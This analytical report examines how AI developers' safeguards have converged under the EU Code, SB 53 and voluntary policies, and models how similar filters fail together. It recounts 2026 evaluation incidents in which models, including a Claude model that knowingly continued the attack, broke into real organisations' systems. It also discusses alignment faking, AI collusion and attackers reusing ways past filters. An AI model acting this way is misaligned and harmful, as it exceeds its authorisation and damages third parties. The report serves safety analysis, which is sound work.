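Copying can be sensible, because a small developer that adopts a leading company's technique may well get a better safeguard than it could have invented. But copying also makes the evidence for a technique look stronger than it is. If eleven developers use a technique because the first one did, only one of the twelve has judged it on its merits.

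### Harmonisation between jurisdictions

Countries with different rules could in principle keep safeguards different. Harmonisation means that their rules become more alike. One possible cause is the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU standards beyond the EU. The effect is *de jure* when other governments pass similar laws, and *de facto* when companies apply EU standards to their products elsewhere, even where no law requires it.

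Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a company would sell its EU-compliant product everywhere. The EU market is too large to abandon, so the company builds a compliant product and then must decide whether to make a second version for everyone else. If the two versions have to diverge early in development, which they call "early forking", the company has to maintain two sets of technology. A single version can be cheaper, even if it is stricter than the law requires in most places.

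By this reasoning, some AI safeguards should spread more readily than others. A developer that wanted to filter training data only for Europe would have to train two models. Weight security is also hard to divide by region, because a thief who copies the weights from a poorly protected server in one country gets the same model that Europeans use. Output filters are much easier to vary by region. OpenAI already sets looser limits for vetted security professionals than for other users of Astra, and a company could similarly set limits by country. The *de facto* effect should therefore be strong for weight security, which is also where the Code comes closest to prescribing designs.

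Anthropic recently began to watermark the output of its Claude models after signing the EU's marking code. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the marks apply "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) also attributes the change to EU rules. Anthropic could perhaps have limited the watermark to European users, but text written in Texas can easily end up on a German website. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a "modest chance" that the EU's disclosure rules would lead companies to label content elsewhere.

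One document can serve several laws, even where they differ. In November 2025, METR revised its sample framework to cover SB 53 as well as the EU Code and added a key showing which passages come from which text. The key also marks passages that come from neither, such as example methods for meeting the Code's open requirements. METR warns that it does not believe the draft is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

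A developer that uses one document to comply with several laws has to include whatever any of them requires. The EU Code, for instance, covers harmful manipulation of large numbers of people, which SB 53 does not. Anthropic's compliance framework seems to have grown this way. When Anthropic published it in December 2025 for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", its summary listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the list, but it gives no reason for the change. Anthropic also keeps a separate voluntary policy for what it considers best practice, so the compliance document doesn't necessarily determine which safeguards it uses.

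The evidence for the *de jure* effect is much weaker. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA reviewed the main candidates and found that few governments had copied the AI Act. Peru had two similar laws, but drafts in Canada and Brazil had stalled. South Korea's law borrowed the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency but not its heavy pre-launch inspections, and it caps fines at about €21,000. Britain, Japan and Singapore chose lighter approaches. Bologa adds that the Act could still have influence abroad if a few large companies find it cheaper to build a single version to EU specifications, because downstream firms would inherit those specifications.

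CSIS finds more agreement between the EU Code and American state bills, but mainly on process. All of them call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and mitigation, but they differ in the models, risks and harms they cover. CSIS attributes the agreement to "coevolution" rather than EU influence, since many of the same companies, academics and campaigners were involved in both the EU and the US. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a failed California bill and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code. If CSIS is right, similar rules can emerge without governments copying each other's laws.

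Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, doubts that the AI Act will set a global standard. He expects something closer to "experimentalist governance", in which governments that are unsure what works try different policies, watch each other's results and copy selectively. One reason is that companies can easily sell different AI applications in different markets. Another is that the Act is mostly procedural and leaves many standards open, so other countries would find it hard to copy.

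Crum's point about separate markets is strongest for products that contain AI, such as cars and medical devices. It is weaker for safeguards in general-purpose models, which a few developers build and supply to many applications. His argument about procedure is more persuasive, because if a country copies a duty to assess risks from Europe, its developers won't necessarily use the same filters as Europe's.

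Crum notes some exceptions, including the Act's transparency duties, which he considers relatively concrete. Anthropic introduced its worldwide watermarks to meet duties from the same article. One case can't establish a pattern, but it fits the idea that EU rules change safeguards abroad mainly when they are specific about the measure. Experimentalism wouldn't guarantee lasting variety either. Crum acknowledges that governments that watch each other closely may converge over time on whichever policies prove effective.

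## How alike AI safeguards have become, and how much of it compliance explains

METR has compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies, most recently in December 2025. It looked for nine elements and counted how many policies contain each one.

| Element | Policies with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | None |
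| Weight security | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The more demanding elements tend to appear in fewer policies. Every policy describes safeguards for released models, but three set no threshold of danger above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Five do not commit to capability elicitation, which is testing thorough enough to bring out everything a model can do.

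A count like this shows only that two policies cover the same topic. METR cautions that "each policy is unique", and its excerpts on weight security show the differences. Meta promised to protect its riskiest models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Amazon named its encryption standard and the certified service that manages its keys. Google DeepMind adopted a scale from the research organisation RAND that ranks security by the attackers it should stop.

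The capability thresholds are less alike than they look. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all ask whether a model could help someone with little or no specialist training make a biological weapon. The answer depends on what help that person is assumed to have without the model. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools. As public tools improve, the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's.

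### The revisions of 2026

Several of the twelve companies have since rewritten their policies or added new ones. The voluntary policies now differ more in some ways, while the documents companies write for regulators have become more alike.

Anthropic made the largest change, rewriting its policy as version 3 in February 2026 and revising it four more times by July. The previous version committed Anthropic to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic makes no unconditional promise about the second. The policy also drops the lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic came to find "overly rigid", and calls for developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe. Two of its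 four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems and one covers automated research. None covers cyberattacks, for which OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the older structure of capability levels and adds a lower tier for harms that are significant but not severe. It also recommends stronger security for the weights of models with dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The recommendation rises from RAND's second level in the 2025 version to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing.

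Alongside their voluntary policies, some companies now publish a second document for legal purposes. Anthropic's was the first from a major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Since Anthropic added manipulation to its own compliance document, the two documents have covered nearly the same risks, even though the companies' voluntary policies still differ on something as basic as whether to set a cyber threshold.

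Meta has partly converged. Its 2025 policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. In April 2026 it replaced that policy with one that Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as broader and more rigorous. The new list of risk domains, given in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, adds loss of control but not manipulation.

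### Which safeguards protect the models

Policies are only weak evidence of which safeguards developers use, because a developer may well use some that its policy doesn't mention. The table below shows what five developers disclose about protection against biological and cyber misuse. OpenAI's row describes safeguards on a released model, while the rows for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI describe policies.

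| Developer and document | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Refusal training; two tiers of classifiers; outside red-teaming | The same, with looser limits for vetted security professionals |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy (July 2026) | Classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users; red-teaming; bug bounties; threat intelligence | No threshold or matching safeguards; the compliance document covers cyber risk |
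| Google DeepMind, voluntary policy (April 2026) | May include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak patching, user verification and bug bounties | The same list |
| Meta, evaluation report (July 2026) | "Multi-layered mitigations" | "Multi-layered mitigations" |
| xAI, voluntary policy (August 2025) | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted test questions | Basic refusal policy |

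OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe largely the same safeguards. All three monitor use in some form, check the identity of certain users, and have outsiders look for weaknesses, sometimes by paying bug bounties for reported flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic also both describe classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

Companies differ more in how strongly they commit to safeguards than in which techniques they choose. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed for this purpose. Google DeepMind promises to develop a suite of safeguards and assess whether they reduce the risk enough, but it lists only measures that the suite "may include".

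xAI's row is over a year old and looks like the outlier. However, the reason xAI gave for relying on refusals was that outside tests had put its models below a human professional at realistic cyberattacks. METR quotes xAI's plan to reassess this with each release. So the gap may have reflected weaker models at the time more than a different idea of how to protect them.

Meta has not signed the EU Code, but it has also adopted the general idea of layered protection. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta rated the model "high risk" before mitigation and judged that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every domain. However, "layers" could describe many quite different designs.

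There is little evidence that AI safeguards share components. The overlaps that developers disclose are mostly in tests, which aren't part of any safeguard. For example, xAI built its biology and chemistry benchmark with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and it measures excessive flattery with a method that Anthropic introduced.

Hardware may be a more important case. Amazon trains its models on machines from its own cloud business, which have confidential computing built in. Any other developer that rents those machines gets the same protection, including its flaws. Such sharing could be common but not appear in safety policies, because the component belongs to the cloud company.

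### Who copied whom

Two publications compare company practice with the EU Code. METR prints the relevant passages of the Code and SB 53 below its excerpts from company policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares eight developers with the Code's rules on misuse safeguards and security. These comparisons show where companies and the Code agree, but dates and wording are needed to tell which copied the other.

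Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same basic structure, tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, before the Code required measurable risk tiers or SB 53 addressed thresholds. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023. OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* dates its first version to 17 May 2024.

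Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for this. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, and that the principles behind the voluntary policies helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. Anthropic has an interest in telling the story this way, and Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's, but the order of events is right.

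Some of the Code's security measures may also have come from industry. Amazon, a large signatory, describes its encryption, key management and confidential computing as part of its "existing security approach", so it probably used all three routinely before the Code listed them.

Copying in the other direction is easiest to see in OpenAI's compliance document. Most of its definition of weapons risks appears word for word in the Code, including the phrase "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording about failure to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" with SB 53's list of crimes that a model might commit without human oversight.

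The history of manipulation as a risk category also suggests that the Code explains some of the similarity. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). A year later, "harmful manipulation", the Code's term, was one of the four categories in OpenAI's compliance document. Meta, which has not signed the Code, leaves the category out. However, METR found no such category in the 2025 policies of Amazon, Microsoft or xAI, which had all signed at least the safety chapter.

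It is less clear that any of this changed a safeguard. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor use after release instead of testing models beforehand. Its upper tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat, almost word for word, the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of its own 2025 policy. In these areas, the Code led OpenAI to put new headings on material it had already written.

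Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ is the best candidate for a substantive change made to comply with the Code. It adds the same two kinds of attacker that a signatory's Security Goal has to cover. Google may have had other reasons for adding them, since both are obvious threats. But it made the change after signing the Code, and in the area where the Code is most specific.

Copying can also be circular. METR's sample framework draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's comparison of company policies. A new company that starts from the sample therefore inherits ideas that regulators took from the first companies.

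### Explanations other than compliance

The early convergence can't be the result of complying with the Code or SB 53, because neither existed yet. Developers could in principle have been anticipating regulation, since EU lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act in 2023. But Anthropic's stated aim was closer to shaping rules than anticipating them, as it says it hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws".

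Voluntary commitments explain much of the later spread of AI safety policies. METR first compared these policies in August 2024, when it covered three, and by December 2025 it had twelve to compare. The Seoul commitments gave companies a reason to write a policy but little guidance on which filter to build.

A common source better explains the content of the policies. OpenAI says its approach draws on METR's original proposal and on industry best practice. Google DeepMind cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, the British government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as part of the discussion that informed its framework. Staff who change employers probably carry ideas with them too. For instance, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. But nobody has traced a particular safeguard to a particular hire.

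Anthropic has encouraged others to imitate it. In 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described the company's policy as an example from which others "might draw inspiration". Its current policy also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match or exceed the performance of a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and costs no more to implement. Anthropic could do so with a different design, but copying would often be quicker.

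Google DeepMind's framework also links its safeguards to those of competitors, which could lower standards as well as raise them. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider how well other public models are protected, because releasing its model adds less danger if an equally capable one has few safeguards. It may also accept weight security that matches that of similar models elsewhere. Two companies that both reasoned this way could end up with equally weak protection without any regulator asking for it.

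The remaining possibility is that developers use classifiers because classifiers work. According to Anthropic, it built its input and output classifiers to meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, and some other companies have since built similar ones. Anthropic activated that standard in May 2025, two months before the Code came out. By August, OpenAI and Google had models that warranted similar caution. The three companies faced the same new problem, so they could well have chosen the same remedy without a rule requiring it.

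Compliance explains well the recent similarity in risk categories and the new legal documents, and it may explain some changes in weight security. It does not explain misuse safeguards well, because their main ideas are older than the rules and the Code leaves their design open. Shared research, imitation and the fact that developers face the same problem together explain those safeguards better. The rules could still make the shared design harder to abandon in future, but the evidence so far is mostly about how the design spread.

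### What would separate the explanations

The natural test is to compare signatories of the Code with non-signatories, before and after August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Suppose each group has ten developers, and in early 2025 four signatories and two non-signatories filter their models' outputs. A year later, nine signatories and six non-signatories do, an increase of five and four. If the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace, signing the Code explains only one of the five new adoptions among signatories.

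In reality the comparison would be messier, for several reasons.

- **Companies prepared early.** The drafts were public, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral had all said they would sign by 22 July, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). The "before" measurement would have to come from well before August.
- **The models changed at the same time.** Several signatories' models approached a dangerous level of biological skill in mid-2025. Filters that appeared then could be a response to the models and not to the Code.
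- **Companies chose whether to sign.** When Anthropic announced that it would, it said the Code advanced values it had "long championed". Signatories may have been more alike from the start.
- **The non-signatories aren't untouched.** The AI Act applies to them as well if they sell in the EU, and they can copy what signatories do.

Chinese developers might make a better comparison group than Meta, which is also large enough to fall under SB 53. The Future of Life Institute includes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in its comparison, but the five company safety policies it names all belong to Western developers. If the Chinese companies' models had the same layered filters, neither the Code nor the published policies would be needed to explain the design. Very different safeguards would be harder to interpret, because Chinese law and the companies' habit of releasing model weights could both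 explain the difference.

A comparison within companies would avoid some of these problems. The Code specifies measures for weight security but lets companies choose their misuse safeguards. If compliance drives design, signatories' weight security should have converged more since 2025 than their misuse filters have. Comparing the two within the same companies would largely cancel out differences in size and general attitude to safety. Researchers would need to measure the change and not just current similarity, because standard encryption was common long before the Code.

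They would also need details that developers don't publish. The AI Office is better placed, since signatories have to record why they chose each safeguard. Companies might not be candid in those records, because they know a regulator may read them. But if engineers at several companies had considered another design and dropped it because it would be hard to justify, the records would be the most likely place to find evidence of that.

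## When similar safeguards fail together

Leading developers now describe much the same filters and refusal training, but they seem to build them separately. Two filters that different engineers trained on different data could still let through the same dangerous request. The third premise is that this happens often enough to matter. Software engineers studied a version of this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and comparing the outputs, a method that depended on the teams making different mistakes.

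### Why building separately is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee's basic model, published in 1985, concerns programs but works equally well for filters. If a great many teams each built a filter by the same method, θ(x) would be the share of those filters that fail on a case x, such as a dangerous question in a particular wording. Harder cases have a higher θ.

If two of the teams work separately, both their filters fail on case x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all cases gives the chance of joint failure:

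E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so E[θ]² is how often both filters would fail if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much the difficulty differs from case to case. It can't be negative, so two filters built by the same method fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every case is equally hard. This happens even if the teams don't copy each other, because they find the same cases difficult.

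Suppose θ is 0.01 on half the cases and 0.19 on the rest, perhaps because the method works well in English and badly in other languages. Each filter then fails on 10% of cases overall. Independent filters would both fail on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of cases. Two filters built by this method both fail on 0.0001 of the English cases and 0.0361 of the others. The average is 0.0181, which exceeds the independent rate by 0.0081, the variance of θ.

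Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to safeguards built by two different methods, A and B. The chance of joint failure becomes:

E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to be weak on the same cases. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If method B is weak on English and strong on other languages, the chance of joint failure is 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019 on every case, which is lower than if the two methods failed independently. This is the reasoning behind forced diversity, the requirement to build safeguards by different methods so that they fail on different cases.

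At the other extreme, the two developers could rely entirely on the same component. Any attack that gets past it would work against both developers, so they fail together 10% of the time.

| Two safeguards that each fail on 10% of cases | Both fail | Chance that the second fails if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods with opposite weak spots | 0.0019 | 1.9% |
| Independent failures | 0.01 | 10% |
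| Same method, built separately | 0.0181 | 18.1% |
| One shared component | 0.10 | 100% |

Two safeguards that use the same method have a failure correlation of only 0.09, where 0 means they fail independently and 1 means they always fail together. Using the same method still nearly doubles the number of joint failures, while sharing a component multiplies it by ten. The public evidence suggests that AI developers share techniques but few components, which would put them in the third row of the example rather than the fourth.

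The numbers are invented, and the opposite weak spots are unusually favorable to mixing methods. Different methods may well be weak on the same cases. For example, a request that looks entirely innocent could get past both a filter and refusal training. Even then, because (θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)² is never negative, a pair with one safeguard of each kind fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair.

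But that average can hide a bad method. If method A fails on 1% of cases and method B on 50%, and every case is equally hard, two A safeguards will both fail on 0.01% of cases, while an A and a B will both fail on 0.5%. Forced diversity therefore makes most sense when the methods are about equally good.

### People and coding agents writing the same program

In 1986, Knight and Leveson used 27 programs, written separately from one specification, to test whether their failures were independent. As Ghanem (2026) summarises in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent failures would, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

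The experiment is relevant to AI safeguards because the 27 programs had no component in common. The programmers each wrote their own code, but they worked from the same specification and had a similar education. Engineers at competing AI companies likewise often draw on the same published research and share a professional background.

Two 2026 preprints, one of them by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write software with little supervision, in place of people. Ghanem reports that both still found substantial common-mode failure, meaning that separately generated programs failed in the same way. Neither experiment tested safeguards, however, and a program that gives a wrong answer on an unusual input is only a rough stand-in for a filter that someone is trying to get past.

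An error in a shared specification can also cause joint failures. Checks on the finished program don't catch it, because the program meets the specification. The equivalent for AI would be a reference framework that left out a type of threat. Several developers could then train separate classifiers on their own data, test them thoroughly against the framework's list and all miss the same threat. A shared document can therefore cause joint failures even when developers share no techniques or components, although only among those who don't look beyond the document.

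### Errors that language models have in common

AI safeguards increasingly consist of AI models, which gives separate developers more ways to make the same mistake. Ghanem uses the term "generative substrate" for the things that shape a model's errors, including its training data, the older models it descends from, its safety training and the tools around it. Two models can share some of these without sharing others. For instance, competing companies train on much of the same public text, even if neither has access to the other's model.

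Engineering standards usually define independence in terms of organisation. Under IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, independence depends on whether the checkers are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. Ghanem objects that two companies can pass that test and still have the same blind spots, because they license the same model or trained their models on the same data. A human reviewer can also lose independence by reading the machine's verdict before forming an opinion.

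Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities. The models differed only slightly and made broadly the same coding errors. This suggests similar weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often two models fail on the same task, which the Eckhardt–Lee model requires.

Goel and colleagues came closer to measuring that. They compared models' mistakes after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance, which is high for accurate models. Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will give the same answer 82% of the time even if their errors are independent. After this adjustment, they found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. They argue that this weakens schemes in which one model supervises another.

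Rising correlation doesn't necessarily mean more joint failures. Suppose the filters in the earlier example improve, so that θ falls from 0.01 to 0 on the easy cases and from 0.19 to 0.18 on the hard ones. The joint failure rate falls from 0.0181 to 0.0162, but it is now twice the 0.0081 that independence would predict, up from 1.81 times. The correlation has risen because the remaining failures are concentrated on the hard cases. If the same is happening to language models, users are safer than before, but a second filter of the same kind adds less protection than its own failure rate suggests.

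Panickssery and colleagues found that models acting as evaluators can recognise their own output and prefer it. If a developer uses one model family both to produce answers and to filter them, the filter might therefore be too lenient, though preferring an answer is a different error from failing to notice that it is dangerous.

Developers could measure how often their filters fail together. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio for a system that produces flaws and another that should catch them, and the same ratio can be used for two filters. If two filters each miss 1,000 of the same 10,000 dangerous requests and their failures are independent, about 100 requests should get past both. If 181 do, the ratio is 1.81. None of the studies above measured this ratio for the filters of competing AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results on shared components, which is a reason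 to measure the ratio rather than guess it from how the filters were built.

### Weaknesses shared by alignment techniques

Besides using filters, developers train models to behave well, and the techniques for doing so may share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2026) compared seven of these alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They asked which of seven conditions, which they call failure modes, would leave each technique with a real chance of failing.

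Dung and Mai list several failure modes for safety techniques. A model may fake good behaviour early in training, or AI systems may collude with each other. A model's abilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it, and good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. Narrow training, for example on insecure code, may make a model behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Finally, developers may be unwilling or unable to spend the money or accept the loss of performance that a technique requires.

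| Technique | How it works | Failure modes (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Rewards answers that human raters prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Uses an AI rater that follows written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
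| Representation engineering | Finds and changes internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains on the results | 2 |

These counts come from the paper's table. The text is more negative in two places, describing a jump in capabilities as a definite weakness of Scientist AI and iterated amplification as possibly prone to both deception and collusion.

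The techniques in the top three rows share five failure modes. They are also cheap because they fit into the way developers already train models, and Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to this shared training process. If cost leads most developers to choose among these three, their models could have the same weaknesses even if no rule requires these techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because they share only one failure mode in the table, which is that good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations.

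Dung and Mai also show how much independence matters. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, the chance of all ten failing would be 10%, and nine of the techniques would add nothing. Most real cases should fall in between. With the θ values from the earlier example, ten techniques built by the same method would all fail about three times in 100 million. That is roughly 300 times as often as if their failures were independent, but still far less often than one technique alone would fail.

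Dung and Mai's paper is theoretical, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They chose the failure modes themselves and judged by argument whether each one applied. Two techniques that share a failure mode won't necessarily fail together. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is high for both techniques under the shared condition, but it may be well below 1. Dung and Mai were also comparing possible layers within one system, so their results apply to competing developers only as far as those developers rely on the same techniques.

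### One evaluator and four developers

In 2026, safeguards at several developers failed because of the same outside evaluator. The evaluator, Irregular, is an Israeli security company that tests unreleased models for hacking ability by giving them simulated networks to break into. Some of its test environments had live internet access although the developers believed they were isolated, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations. The isolation was a safeguard meant to limit the harm a model could do while people tested its abilities.

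Anthropic was the first of the four to report this. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents across six runs. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so at first they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its partner Irregular, and says either company could have caught the problem by checking internet access or monitoring the tests more closely. Anthropic now counts four incidents, all in tests built by Irregular.

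The other developers' accounts came out over the next seven weeks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. In a test in early July, an unreleased version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

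Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces the publicly reported cases to a single test scenario, in which a model plays the assistant of a malicious employee who wants access to company data. Irregular normally checks that the names of its fictional companies don't belong to real ones, but this time it missed a little-known website. Because internet access was on, the model attacked that website in a handful of runs. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

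In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" and that the models had not defeated them. Irregular often has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. Lahav said the fix was simple and took less than a day.

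Irregular describes one scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three original incidents involved a different one. Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. For common-cause failure, the root cause matters more than the number of incidents. In a statement to Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), Irregular itself described the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

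The July attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, doesn't belong on this list. OpenAI's models escaped from a different test environment by exploiting a vulnerability, and OpenAI says the case is separate. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company’s system* also reports that no outside evaluator gave the models access. But 虎嗅网's *谷歌承认Gemini在安全测试中自主入侵三家企业* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, wrongly attributes the Hugging Face attack to one of Irregular's tests.

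### How a shared evaluator became a common cause

Irregular ran its customers' models in environments it had built, so every customer's protection depended partly on Irregular's settings. An evaluator that only reads documents or sends questions to a developer's own system would not create this risk.

Anthropic ran its models in these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses on released versions, because it wanted to measure what they could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI also reduced safeguards for its tests. This makes sense when testing hacking ability, but it removes filters that differ between companies and makes the tests depend more on isolation, which all the companies used.

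The models still behaved differently. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack, while in another, a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a common cause can put several developers at risk without causing the same amount of harm each time.

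The failures were also hard to spot. Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of finding an affected one. EconoTimes dates Anthropic's fourth incident to January, so the problem may have gone unnoticed for about six months before the review in July.

Sharing an evaluator did help once somebody had found the problem. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different evaluator with the same fault, one company's discovery would not have led so directly to the others'. The public benefited less, because Google didn't confirm its case until September.

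A smaller case involves the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests models from several developers. In late July it deliberately gave models internet access during a hacking test but didn't clearly tell them how they could use it. Digital Trends reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online 19 times across 122 runs. OpenAI says its model was responsible for two of the 19. One assessor's instructions may therefore have contributed to problems with two developers' models. Without knowing how many runs each model had, we can't tell much from this split about which was safer.

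Developers may have converged on Irregular because there are few alternatives, rather than to comply with the EU Code. The Code generally requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, but Meta used Irregular without having signed it. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) relays CNBC's description of Irregular as one of a small number of organisations, along with METR and Apollo Research, that can run advanced cyber tests. Anthropic also says it uses outside partners because they offer more varied tests than it could build alone.

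The Code may still have contributed, because the other three developers had signed it. Finding out would require knowing when and why each of them hired Irregular. The case does show that a rule about independent evaluators can leave this kind of risk in place. Such rules require the evaluator to be independent of the developer. Four developers can all meet that requirement by hiring the same outside company, but their evaluations will then not be independent of each other.

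### Attackers who choose their cases

Nobody was trying to defeat Irregular's isolation, but many safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks. This raises an objection to measuring failure correlation at all. Eckhardt and Lee average over a fixed mix of cases, as if requests arrived at random, whereas an intelligent attacker looks for the cases most likely to work. A correlation measured on ordinary test questions may therefore be a poor guide to how often safeguards fail together under attack.

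The objection is right about the average, but it strengthens the case against similar safeguards. If an attacker discovers that the two filters built by the same method both struggle with languages other than English, and so avoids English, the chance that both fail rises from 0.0181 to 0.0361. If the filters have opposite weak spots, the chance is 0.0019 in any language, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing the language. Joint failure is therefore 19 times as likely for the similar pair as for the opposite pair against this attacker, up from about 9.5 times on random cases.

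When the safeguards belong to different developers, attackers can also look for a separate weakness in each filter, so they don't need one request that defeats both. Given enough time, they may succeed against any pair of imperfect safeguards, but similarity affects how much of their work on one they can reuse on the other.

Suppose an attacker has found ten unrelated ways past one developer's filter and tries them all on a second developer's. Based on the percentages in the first table, at least one is certain to work if the filters share a component. The chance is about 86% if the filters were built by the same method, 65% if their failures are independent and 17% if they have opposite weak spots. Trying many attacks therefore narrows the gap between similar and independent filters, but filters with opposite weak spots are still much harder to get past.

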